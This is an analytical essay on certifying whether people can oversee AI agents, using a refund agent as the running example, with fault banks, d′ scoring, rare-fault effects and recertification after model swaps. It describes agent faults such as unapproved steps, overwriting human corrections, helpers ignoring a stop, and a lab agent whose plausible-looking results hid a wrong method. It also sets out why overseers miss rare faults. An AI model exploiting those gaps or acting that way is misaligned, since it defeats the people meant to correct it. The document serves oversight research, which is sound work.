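An agent's mistakes differ in how far they can be undone. Restoring a deleted file from the recycle bin brings back the original state. Asking a customer to return a mistaken refund only compensates for the mistake, and it may fail. Once a stranger has read a confidential email, the disclosure can't be reversed. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats recovery after a harmful action as a neglected problem, separate from prevention.

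Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude made these classifications too, and it could see little of the systems around each action. Even at this low rate, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action if they were spread evenly. In practice they probably cluster, so that many tasks have none and some, like paying refunds, consist mostly of them.

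Providers can often make an action reversible by changing how the agent does it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and staged execution where the task allows. The refund company could hold every payment for an hour. At 50 refunds an hour, about 50 payments would be waiting at any time, and the employee could be sure of stopping any of them. Customers would wait slightly longer. The delay would not make a correction likely, because the employee would still have only 72 seconds on average to spend on each refund.

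### What a test bench can verify

Testers can check much of this without recruiting participants. They can run the agent in a copy of the company's systems, trigger each control by script, and compare the records from before and after.

| Control | What testers could do | A fault they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Compare the approved plan with the agent's actions | The agent adds a step that nobody approved |
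| Approval prompt | Change the order after the prompt appears, then approve it | The agent pays the old amount |
| "Never" rule | Try every tool that the rule should block | A tool with a harmless name gets through |
| Takeover | Correct a record by hand and return control | The agent overwrites the correction |
| Stop | Press it at full load, with helper agents running | A helper keeps sending payments |
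| Undo | Reverse an action after later steps have used its result | The later steps keep the wrong figure |

Yan's study includes a test of the third kind. A language model sorted software tools into categories such as spending or deleting, so users could forbid a whole category. In a simulation, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. When uncertain cases went to the user instead, 11% could still run without review. An ordinary product might do better, because Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools. Still, users could not have discovered the gap from the settings page.

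It is also worth testing what an agent does when nobody responds. Prerelease documentation from Microsoft describes an agent that asks a person named in its settings when it needs confirmation. A tester could name somebody who never replies and see whether the agent waits, gives up or carries on.

A bench test can also measure how long an overseer has to intervene. *ReplayRCA* (2026) puts an AI supervisor in charge of an agent in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor sees the run so far and can let the action proceed or replace it with another. It can intervene only once, and both missed mistakes and needless interventions count against it. A certifier could use a similar set-up to insert a known good correction at successive points and find the last point at which it still prevents the harm. If that point comes 20 seconds after the fault appears on the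 screen, and people need a minute to read the record, the certifier can fail the interface without recruiting any participants.

People may not stop or correct an agent even when they have plenty of time. An AI supervisor reads the whole record at every checkpoint with no lapse in attention, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often the employee would succeed.

### Minutes, knowledge and permission

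Some obstacles to intervention lie outside the interface. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users often have to do their own work while supervising the agent that helps with it. The experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents in real time. Most gave them small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards, which is reasonable when a mistake stays in a draft but much less so when the agent is changing a live system.

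Reading the record of what agents did can take more time than an overseer has. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need about half an hour to read them.

Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was evaluating agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its results fell within the accepted range, and the team at first thought it had succeeded. They learned only by reviewing its method that it had used one fly's data for the whole group, whose average happened to be close. For another task, the lead researcher explained that a one-frame error can arise because one programming language counts from zero and another from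 one. Every label then attaches to the wrong moment, but the graph still looks plausible.

A stop button would not have helped someone who didn't know that researchers should average each fly separately. This laboratory was also a favourable setting, because its experts had the task of examining the agents and could run them again. A customer-service employee with a queue of customers has neither advantage.

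Overseers may also lack the authority to fix what they find. One developer had to ask another team to set up the agent, did not choose its model, and lived with the results. Such a person can reject bad work but cannot change the settings that keep producing it. Passi and Singh recommend that companies assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to act. An overseer without these mainly serves to take the blame. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies should rotate overseers and teach them to recognise their own fatigue.

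A certifier can check some of these conditions in documents, such as whether the refund employee may stop the agent without asking a manager. How the company reacts to a mistaken stop matters just as much. A 20-minute halt would delay about 17 refunds. If the employee is blamed for those delays after a false alarm, but not for a wrong refund that nobody notices, then not stopping the agent is the safest choice for the employee.

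## How would a test of an agent's oversight interface be run?

No regulator appears to have published a full protocol for testing whether people can supervise an AI agent through its interface. The protocol proposed below takes most of its parts from other fields, and the last column shows their sources and what is new.

| Step | What the testers do | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the conditions | Write down the model version, task, settings, workload and type of overseer | Car and medical device rules; adding the model version and workload is new |
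| 2. Build a fault bank | Collect mistakes to plant, grade them by severity and visibility, and keep them confidential | Airport screening and Spain's forced-error mode; the grading is new |
| 3. Recruit overseers | Find people like the real ones and give them only the normal training | Medical device tests |
| 4. Run the sessions | Have people supervise for at least half a shift, with mostly correct decisions and the usual interruptions | Nuclear simulator tests and research on rare targets |
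| 5. Score each fault | Record whether the overseer noticed it, responded correctly and was in time | Programming experiments and nuclear risk analysis |
| 6. Compare interfaces | Test a plain interface with the same faults | Research on interface design; making it part of certification is new |
| 7. Apply the pass rule | Use criteria written before the first session | Nuclear control room tests |

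For the refund company, the conditions might be one model version, 400 requests a day per overseer, approval prompts above €200, and customer-service staff with two days of training. If users can turn the prompts off, the testers should also try the least restrictive setting.

The plain interface in step 6 could be a list of the agent's actions with a stop button. The comparison matters because a score depends heavily on the choice of faults, as *Looks Fine to Me* showed. A score of 60% could mean a good interface with hard faults or a poor one with easy faults. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing oversight designs in controlled experiments. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments of this kind, in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted.

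### Building the fault bank

Mistakes that testers invent may be easier or stranger than real ones. The *ReplayRCA* benchmark uses mistakes that agents made in its simulated back office. Its tasks contain traps that would suit a refund test, such as an outdated policy alongside the current one, two customers with the same name, and an earlier refund that the agent must deduct. Software generates new cases from these patterns, so nobody can memorise the next set, but a provider could still learn the patterns.

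The benchmark keeps a failed run only if the agent recovers by itself in at most one of five replays from the same point. Without this check, an overseer could get credit for stopping a mistake that the agent would have corrected anyway.

In the benchmark, 18 of the 25 successful runs mixed in as controls came from a model that had produced none of the failures, so its writing style could have revealed that those runs were successful. A test with people should avoid this problem by taking the correct and faulty decisions from the same agent.

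Each fault then needs a grade for severity, since a €5 overpayment matters less than €900 sent to a stranger. It also needs one for visibility. Gaube and colleagues explain that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems, which suggests a scale like this one:

| Where the evidence is | Example |
|---|---|
| On the same line of the dashboard | The customer asked for €40 and the agent paid €400 |
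| One click away | The warehouse record shows no returned shoes |
| In a record that arrives later | The parcel turns up the next day with different shoes in it |
| Only in another system | The customer's bank has already reversed the charge |

Someone who can see only the dashboard can't catch a fault of the last kind. It still belongs in the test, because leaving it out would hide a defect in the interface.

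### Following a fault to the end

Testers start the clock when evidence of the fault becomes available and stop it when the overseer's correction takes effect. The deadline comes from the bench test.

Suppose the dashboard shows 95% of the refund agent's faults. The employee notices 60% of those, responds correctly to 90% of the ones they notice, and completes 80% of the correct responses in time. The "correct response" figure combines understanding the fault with choosing what to do. The share of faults stopped is:

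0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.41

At two wrong refunds a day, the employee stops about 0.8 and lets 1.2 through. The breakdown also helps the company decide what to improve. If it held payments long enough for every correct response to arrive in time, the share of wrong refunds stopped would rise from 41% to 51%. A better display would have to raise the share of faults noticed from 60% to 75% to achieve the same gain, which is probably much harder.

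It is easy to tell whether someone has stopped a refund. In a longer task, a sensible correction may fail, or the agent may succeed despite a bad one. *ReplayRCA* deals with this by restoring the situation before the intervention and continuing from there several times, both with the supervisor's correction and with the agent's original action:

effect of the correction = success rate with it − success rate without it

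A tester could score people's corrections the same way if the agent runs in a copy of the company's systems.

Showing people a finished run and asking what went wrong would be cheaper than a live session, but it may measure a different skill. In *ReplayRCA*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of five at preventing them live. Its score was 14.5 percentage points lower when it supervised the same runs live. The result may not hold for people, but it is a reason to keep the test live.

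### Hits, false alarms and d′

An overseer who flagged every refund would notice every fault, so the test also has to count false alarms. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise. The theory uses two rates:

hit rate = faulty actions flagged / all faulty actions

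false-alarm rate = correct actions flagged / all correct actions

The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell faulty actions from correct ones. In the study by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, programmers who judged AI-written assertions had a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

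The refund employee notices 60% of the faults that the dashboard shows. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. If the faults that the dashboard hides are included, the hit rate falls to 57% and d′ to 1.8. These are fairly good scores, but only about one flag in 18 is right, because the employee notices 1.14 faults a day and wrongly flags about 20 of the 398 correct refunds. At five minutes per flag, checking them takes an hour and three quarters a day.

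The same employee would look much better in a test where half of the refunds were wrong. With 100 faulty and 100 correct refunds, the employee would flag 60 of the faulty ones and 5 of the correct ones, so 92% of the flags would be right. Testers therefore have to recalculate this percentage using the agent's real error rate.

An overseer with a given d′ can be more or less willing to flag things. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI overseers, separates how different good and bad work look to an overseer from how much evidence the overseer needs before rejecting something. The second quantity is called the criterion. The refund employee could have any of these results with the same d′ of 1.9:

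| Willingness to flag | False-alarm rate | Hit rate for faults shown | False alarms a day | Faults noticed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 33% | 4 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 5% | 60% | 20 | 1.1 |
| High | 20% | 85% | 80 | 1.6 |

A new dashboard that raised the hit rate from 60% to 85% might only have made people more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that overall accuracy can also hide such a change, because people using two different decision aids can be equally accurate while applying different standards of evidence. A certificate should state the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and d′ together.

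The index d′ becomes unreliable when there are few trials. A perfect hit rate would make it infinite, so researchers adjust the rate. With *n* faults, *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of 100% with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, so five catches out of five count as 90%. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the redesigned action trace, people caught as many wrong answers with it as with the old one, but with the old one they wrongly rejected two right answers. If a tester pooled everyone's judgements and made the same kind of adjustment, this difference of two judgements would raise d′ from 1.5 with the old trace to 2.1 with the new one.

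### How many faults and how many people?

If overseers catch all 10 faults in a test, their true hit rate could still be as low as 74%, because overseers with that rate would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90% takes 29 independent trials without a miss (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

Several trials with the same person are not independent, since a careful person tends to do well on all of them. Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect":

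design effect = 1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation

With five faults per person and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The test then needs 29 × 2.2 ≈ 64 trials, which takes 13 people. With ten faults per person, it would need about 108 trials from 11 people, so doubling everyone's workload would reduce the number of recruits by only two. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot study would have to estimate the actual value.

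A rule that allows no misses is also harsh. An interface with a true hit rate of 95% would fail it 77% of the time, even with 29 independent trials. The alternatives need more people:

| What the test has to show | Independent trials | People, with five faults each |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90%, no misses allowed | 29 | 13 |
| Above 90%, one miss allowed | 46 | 21 |
| Above 50%, if the true rate is 70% | about 37 | 17 |
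| Above 50%, if the true rate is 60% | about 153 | 68 |

The last two rows give the interface an 80% chance of passing. The numbers apply to each claim separately, so a provider making a claim about severe faults needs enough trials with severe faults.

The pass rule should start from the harm that the regulator or company will accept. If the refund company can tolerate one uncorrected mistake a day out of two, its overseers have to stop at least half. The rule could require three results:

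- With 95% confidence, overseers stop more than 50% of severe faults.
- They wrongly flag no more than 5% of correct refunds.
- Their d′ is clearly higher than with the plain list.

At 41%, the employee in the example would fail. People in most experiments with agents caught roughly 40% to 60% of silent faults, so they would fall far short of a 90% threshold.

The 50% and the 5% are choices about acceptable risk and can't be derived from statistics. Before the first session, testers should write down the rule, the planned number of participants and the reasons for excluding anyone's data. Otherwise a provider could keep adding participants until the result looked good.

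### When faults are rare

At the refund agent's normal error rate, an overseer would have to review 1,000 decisions to see five faults. That would take each person two and a half shifts, or about 33 working days in total for 13 people. If testers planted one fault in every 50 decisions, each person would need only five hours, but the test would probably overstate how many faults people catch at work.

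People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when they appeared in 1% of images (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

The effect also occurs among professionals at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The doctors missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

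The overall error rate may understate the problem, because each type of fault is even rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the refund agent's mistakes fall evenly into ten types, each type occurs once in 2,000 decisions, or 0.05% of the time.

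Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but d′ did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may exaggerate the effect. Few of the studies used rates below 1%, and all involved searching images or displays, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to checking refund records. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, perhaps because its task was easy.

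If rarity changes only the criterion, testers can save a lot of time. They would measure d′ in a short session with many faults, then measure the false-alarm rate during normal work, where correct decisions are plentiful. Rearranging the formula predicts the hit rate at work:

z(hit rate) = d′ + z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose people catch 80% of faults in the short session and wrongly flag 15% of correct refunds, which gives a d′ of 1.9. If they flag only 3% of correct refunds at work, the formula predicts that they catch about 50% of faults there.

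This shortcut is new, and the mammogram study suggests that it would be too optimistic. The doctors' false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% at work. From the 20% rate and their laboratory d′ of 1.8, the formula predicts that they would find 83% of the cancers at work, but they found 70%. This is a rough check, because the difference between the false-alarm rates could be chance and 14 doctors with different habits shared the cases at work. Testers could use the shortcut for an early estimate, but the certificate should be based on some sessions with faults at their normal rate.

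Long sessions also matter because a 20-minute test gives people less time to get bored. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most missed rare targets to lapses of attention.

Adding overseers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but increased misses when targets were rare, because most individuals were already missing them. If three people each catch 40% of faults independently, a majority vote catches only 35%. Letting any one of them raise a flag would catch 78%, but if each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the refund team would wrongly flag about 57 refunds a day. A company that uses several overseers should test them as a team, under the decision rule the team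 actually uses.

### People who expect a trap

The doctors in the laboratory session also knew they were in a study, so rarity may explain only part of the difference between 12% and 30%. Participants who suspect planted mistakes look harder for them, like the programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* who suspected a trap after seeing the first results.

Kunar and colleagues tested the effect of expectations by asking 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms. They told one group that most people miss 20% of cancers, and gave them false feedback that they were missing about 40%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than people without feedback, but raised more false alarms, and their d′ did not differ significantly. A test that counted only hits would have made them look more skilled when they were just more willing to report a cancer.

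Participants have to consent to the study, so they will know about it, but testers can limit what they tell them. Testers could say that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, as the company would tell any new employee, but not how many to expect or that some are planted. Participants would agree beforehand that the testers may withhold such details, and would get a full explanation afterwards. Some sessions should contain no planted mistakes, so that nobody can assume one is coming.

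Testers should also give overseers the same feedback they get at work. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after each answer whether it was right. The refund employee rarely finds out about a missed fault, so immediate feedback during the test could make the hit rate lower than it would be at work. A summary of results halfway through could make it higher by making people more alert.

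### Designs tuned to the fault bank

A provider that knows the planted faults could highlight just those on its dashboard, or train its overseers to look for them. Research on visual search suggests that this training would not help overseers find other faults. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 160 students look for two rare targets, the letters T and O. They spread 50 practice trials with feedback through the task. When all of these contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other.

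An outside certifier should hold the bank of test faults and draw from it at random. It should also keep some categories of fault out of the published examples entirely and score them separately. If overseers catch 80% of faults in the published categories but 30% in the withheld ones, the provider has probably prepared for the test.

If the faults used in a test stay secret, a provider that fails cannot learn what its overseers missed, so it cannot challenge the result. The certifier could release the faults after each test and then stop using them. This requires a steady supply of new faults, which is the main reason to generate cases by software.

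### Faults without an agreed right answer

Some decisions are hard to score because reasonable people disagree about them. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants used an agent to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe website. Three results left out some recipes and differed from the researchers' answer, but were still reasonable. One participant noticed an error and thought it was acceptable. People's idea of a correct answer also changed as the agent worked.

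A panel could remove most of these cases. Three experienced refund employees would each judge a proposed fault without knowing the others' answers, and the testers would plant it only if all three called it a mistake. But faults that everyone recognises may also be easier to notice, which would raise the hit rate. To check for this, the testers can have new people look for the faults with the plain interface and make sure enough are hard to find.

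The disputed cases still matter, especially in hiring or public benefits. Testers could use them to check whether overseers found the relevant information, gave a reason consistent with it and knew how to refer the case to someone else. Testers should leave these results out of the hit rate, because disputed cases have no agreed right answer.

### What could a small company afford?

A small company that built its own agent has to bear the whole cost of a test, but the statistics are easier if it has only one overseer. It doesn't need the design effect, which adjusts for drawing conclusions about people who did not take part. With one fault in every 50 decisions, the overseer would see 29 faults in 1,450 decisions, which is less than four days of work at 400 decisions a day. The test would be much better evidence than a checklist, although the result would not apply to a replacement and the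 overseer would soon notice that faults had become more common.

Testing in stages also saves money. If the rule allows no misses, the first miss ends the test, so a company with a poor interface would learn within hours that it had failed. If the rule allows some misses, the testers have to set the stopping points in advance, because repeatedly checking the results makes a lucky pass more likely. Companies in the same industry could also save money by sharing a fault bank and the people who know how to run the test.

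### Could simulated overseers replace people?

An AI model acting as the overseer could review thousands of refunds overnight for little money. Developers already use models in place of customers when they test agents, so there is some evidence about how closely these models resemble people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people act as airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. On a 0 to 100 index of how closely behaviour and ratings matched those of humans, people scored 92.7 against each other and the best simulator scored 76. The simulators were too cooperative, and tended to change course quietly instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. That would be a serious flaw in a simulated overseer, which must object to such mistakes. The models in the study are now old,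 but the more capable ones were not reliably more realistic.

The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Some simulator errors are hard to see from the score. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes part of the task.

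Researchers disagree about whether special training makes simulated users more realistic. *UserProxyBench* cites studies in which models trained to imitate users were more realistic than ordinary assistants playing users. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the four specialised models scored between 47 and 67, below most of the leading general models.

These studies simulate customers rather than overseers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) comes closer, testing an AI reviewer that checked AI-written drafts for planted errors. The reviewer checked more on average when told that errors were common, as one would expect of a person. But in nearly every review, it checked either everything or nothing. A simulator could therefore match people's average behaviour even if no single run resembled a person's work. A tester who relied on such a simulator would learn little about how people divide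 their attention over a long shift.

Simulated overseers can still help before the real test. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites research in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and writing documents. A provider could use simulators to choose the two most promising of ten dashboard designs, and testers could use them to find planted faults that are impossible to detect. To replace people in the final test, a simulator would have to predict which faults people miss on dashboards that its developers had not used to build it. Checking those predictions for the refund dashboard would require running the human test at least once.

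## Does a certificate stay valid as the model, the interface and the users change?

A test with overseers takes a few days, but a company may rely on the result for years. In that time, the provider can replace the model, and the interface or the task can change. For example, the refund agent's approval limit may rise from €200 to €500, or the employee may get 600 refunds a day instead of 400. Overseers can also get used to an agent that is nearly always right.

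A company knows when it installs a new model or redesigns a screen, so a rule can require a new test at that point. Users' habits change gradually and without notice, so there is no obvious point at which to require one.

### Do overseers relax over months?

No published study seems to have spent months following people who supervise AI agents and counting the faults they missed. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval more often than newer users. The finding compares different people, so it doesn't prove that anyone became less careful over time or that more faults were missed.

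There is similar evidence from cars. In one study Mütze cites, drivers became more likely to disengage the longer they had used the assistance. UNECE warns that some drivers may come to mistake a good system for a fully automated one.

None of this shows how long a pass should last. A regulator could set an expiry date of one or two years, but the number would be a guess. A decline in oversight could have a large effect, though. If the refund employee went from stopping 70% of wrong refunds to 40%, the number that got through would double from 0.6 to 1.2 a day, while the dashboard looked exactly the same.

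### How car authorities handle an update

Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to identify the software that matters for the approval, normally with a number called the R171SWIN. The approval form records the number and how to read it. If the car does not store the number, the manufacturer declares the software versions to the authority instead.

The manufacturer must also notify the authority of every modification to the approved vehicle type, including changes to the assistance system's characteristics or design. The authority then has three main options.

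| Option | When it applies | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Recorded details have changed, but an appreciable adverse effect is unlikely | Issues updated pages for the file |
| Extension | Details have changed, and the change also needs further tests, alters the approval form or brings the car under a newer version of the rules | Extends the approval and informs the other countries |
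| New approval | The authority decides, after consulting the manufacturer, that one is necessary | Grants a separate approval |

This would suit AI agents, because correcting a spelling mistake on a dashboard shouldn't require a new trial. But its value depends on which adverse effects the authority considers, because a change can make people worse at supervising an agent without affecting the agent's own performance.

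A recent Dutch case shows how an authority handles a change to what drivers see. In April 2026, the vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a driver assistance system despite its name. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment and testing. In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that drivers can now let the car exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. The system also has a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which RDW says will appear on the display and in the manual.

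RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system works or how the car drives, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). The approval documents therefore did not need amending, and RDW informed nine other EU countries that rely on its approval. The report mentions no trial with drivers.

That decision looks reasonable, because a lower speed margin and a more modest name should both make the system safer. A change in the opposite direction would be more worrying. With a grander name, the car would drive exactly as before, but its drivers might supervise it less.

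### Crash notices and the yearly report

After approval, the manufacturer has to notify the authority "as soon as practical" of any serious crash it learns about. A crash counts as serious if somebody needs medical help or an airbag or similar protection deploys. The rule applies if the assistance was on at the time or had been on in the previous 5 seconds, so a crash is still covered if the system switches itself off just before impact. The manufacturer then investigates whether the system contributed. If a remedy is needed, the authority tells its counterparts in other countries. GlobalAutoRegs records that UNECE's members have since added guidance on sharing this information through a common database.

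The manufacturer also reports at least once a year. The original version of Regulation 171 lists five items for this report, and only one directly concerns whether drivers were supervising.

| Item in the yearly report | What it shows about attention |
|---|---|
| Serious crashes known to the manufacturer | Little, unless an investigation examines what the driver was doing |
| Number of cars, and distance driven with the system active or on stand-by | Nothing by itself |
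| Automatic stops because the driver did not respond | How often the most extreme lapses happen |
| Times the system switched itself off, by cause | Nothing about whether the driver was ready |
| Share of the distance driven with the driver's chosen speed limit above the one the system determined | How drivers use a setting, not whether they watch the road |

The list leaves out the warnings that come before an automatic stop, so a driver who gets ten eyes-on requests an hour and answers each one adds nothing to the count. Because the car already detects these events, reporting them per 1,000 kilometres would take little extra work and could show whether drivers were becoming less attentive.

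If the system changes significantly during the year, the report has to give separate figures for each version. This rule is worth copying for agents, because strong early results could otherwise hide a decline after the change.

RDW has for now raised the reporting frequency for Tesla's system from yearly to monthly. In June 2026, it said nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. Reuters' *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026) worded this as no "serious" incidents. In late November, RDW said it had not needed to intervene over a relevant incident since the approval. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) points out that this does not mean there were no incidents at all.

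The June figures are encouraging, but they cover only about 600 kilometres per car, or ten hours of driving at 60 km/h, which is too little to learn much about habit from. Even with no relevant incident in 24 million kilometres, the true rate could be as high as one per 8 million kilometres (at 95% confidence).

### What the AI Act treats as a change

The hiring agent, unlike the refund agent, is high-risk under the EU AI Act. If its provider changes it after sale, the provider must decide whether the change is a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. The amended Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. It must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

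Human oversight is one of those requirements, so switching to a new model that leaves recruiters unable to spot wrong rejections could be a substantial modification. But the provider can only know this if it measures how many wrong rejections recruiters spot before and after the change.

The exception for planned changes is also a problem because a provider could write in its first assessment that it will replace the model every three months. Read literally, the definition would then exclude each replacement, even if recruiters began to miss more mistakes. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the 2024 text of Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance only if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A sensible plan for any agent would include a similar limit, such as a minimum share of planted mistakes that recruiters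 must still catch after each replacement.

Providers also have to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and reviewing experience from use to see whether they need to correct anything. The definition of this monitoring is broad enough to include planted mistakes but does not mention them. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. If the time recruiters spend on each rejection falls from two minutes to ten seconds, the logs can show the change before anyone complains.

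Incident reports are less useful for this purpose. A "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A recruiter who has stopped reading applications would not meet this definition. A discriminatory rejection could, but it will be reported only if someone discovers it.

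Regulation 171 and the AI Act both require reassessment only after a change to the product, so a change in how people use an unchanged product does not trigger it.

### When the provider swaps the model

If the refund agent's provider installs a new model, several things may change for the employee. The provider might still say that the interface has not changed, because it left the dashboard's code alone.

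| What a new model can change | Example | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| How often it is wrong | Two wrong refunds a month instead of two a day | People miss more faults when faults are rare |
| Which mistakes it makes | It pays a customer with the same name instead of paying too much | The employee has learned to look for other mistakes |
| What it writes | Its explanations become longer and more fluent | The employee may feel more confident without judging better |
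| When it asks for approval | Three prompts a day instead of twelve | The employee has fewer reasons to open a record |
| How fast it works | It clears a morning's requests in ten minutes | There is less time to stop a payment |

A certifier should count any of these as a change to the oversight interface. The agent would need a software identification number like the R171SWIN, covering the model version, its standing instructions, the tools it can use, the approval settings and the dashboard software. If another company runs the model on its own servers, that company would have to announce updates. Otherwise the refund company could lose the basis for its certificate without knowing it.

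Testers can measure some of these differences without recruiting anyone. For example, they could run both models on the same 5,000 past requests and compare the errors, approval prompts and explanations. If the old model makes one error in every 200 requests, it would make about 25 errors, enough to show a large shift in the kinds of mistake. A short trial with overseers may be enough if the models behave almost identically. The trial matters more if the new model makes far fewer errors, even though that is an improvement.

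### False threats in real luggage

Many airports already test their security officers during normal work. The X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer catches it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain that this shows officers threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise seldom get, and measures their performance. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they can screen bags again.

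Officers at the airport in the study caught 88% of the false threats, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. The 51 officers in the main study had done the job for nearly nine years on average. People can apparently do well at a repetitive search task for years, at least when somebody keeps planting false threats. The study didn't test whether the planting keeps them alert, because it had no comparison with officers who never saw false threats.

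It mainly examined whether the images look real. The officers rated 600 of them. In 24%, the threat was badly placed or aligned, for example appearing to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with a bag.

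Unrealistic images could inflate the hit rate. If officers caught all of them, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught only 82% of the realistic ones. Officers might also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, because officers judged two-thirds of the images to be realistic, but they recommend reducing the flaws. Officers may also have recognised some of the stored threats, because each one appeared an average of about 376 times a year at this airport.

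### Planting faults in live refunds

The refund company could do the same by adding invented wrong refunds to its employee's normal list. Unlike a false gun, a planted refund could do harm by sending real money, so the software would have to block the payment whatever the employee does. The customer should be fictitious too, or the employee might phone a real person about a mistake that never happened. The warehouse and bank records would need matching entries so that the fault looks real, and the company would have to keep everything it invented out of its accounts.

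Stopping the agent is harder to test in live use. If the employee responds to a planted fault by halting everything, real customers have to wait. The dashboard could reveal the test as soon as the employee presses the button, before the stop takes effect, but then the test wouldn't show that the button works. The company can check that separately in a copy of the system. For agents that send messages or change shared files, it may be impossible to plant some faults safely outside such a copy. Spain's AESIA recommends forced errors only in test environments.

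The employee should agree to the arrangement beforehand and know that some faults are planted, but not which ones. The dashboard should reveal each fault soon afterwards, so that nobody spends an hour investigating it. The faults should appear at random times, because a revealed fault may make the employee more alert for a while, as a visible failure may have done in *Looks Fine to Me*.

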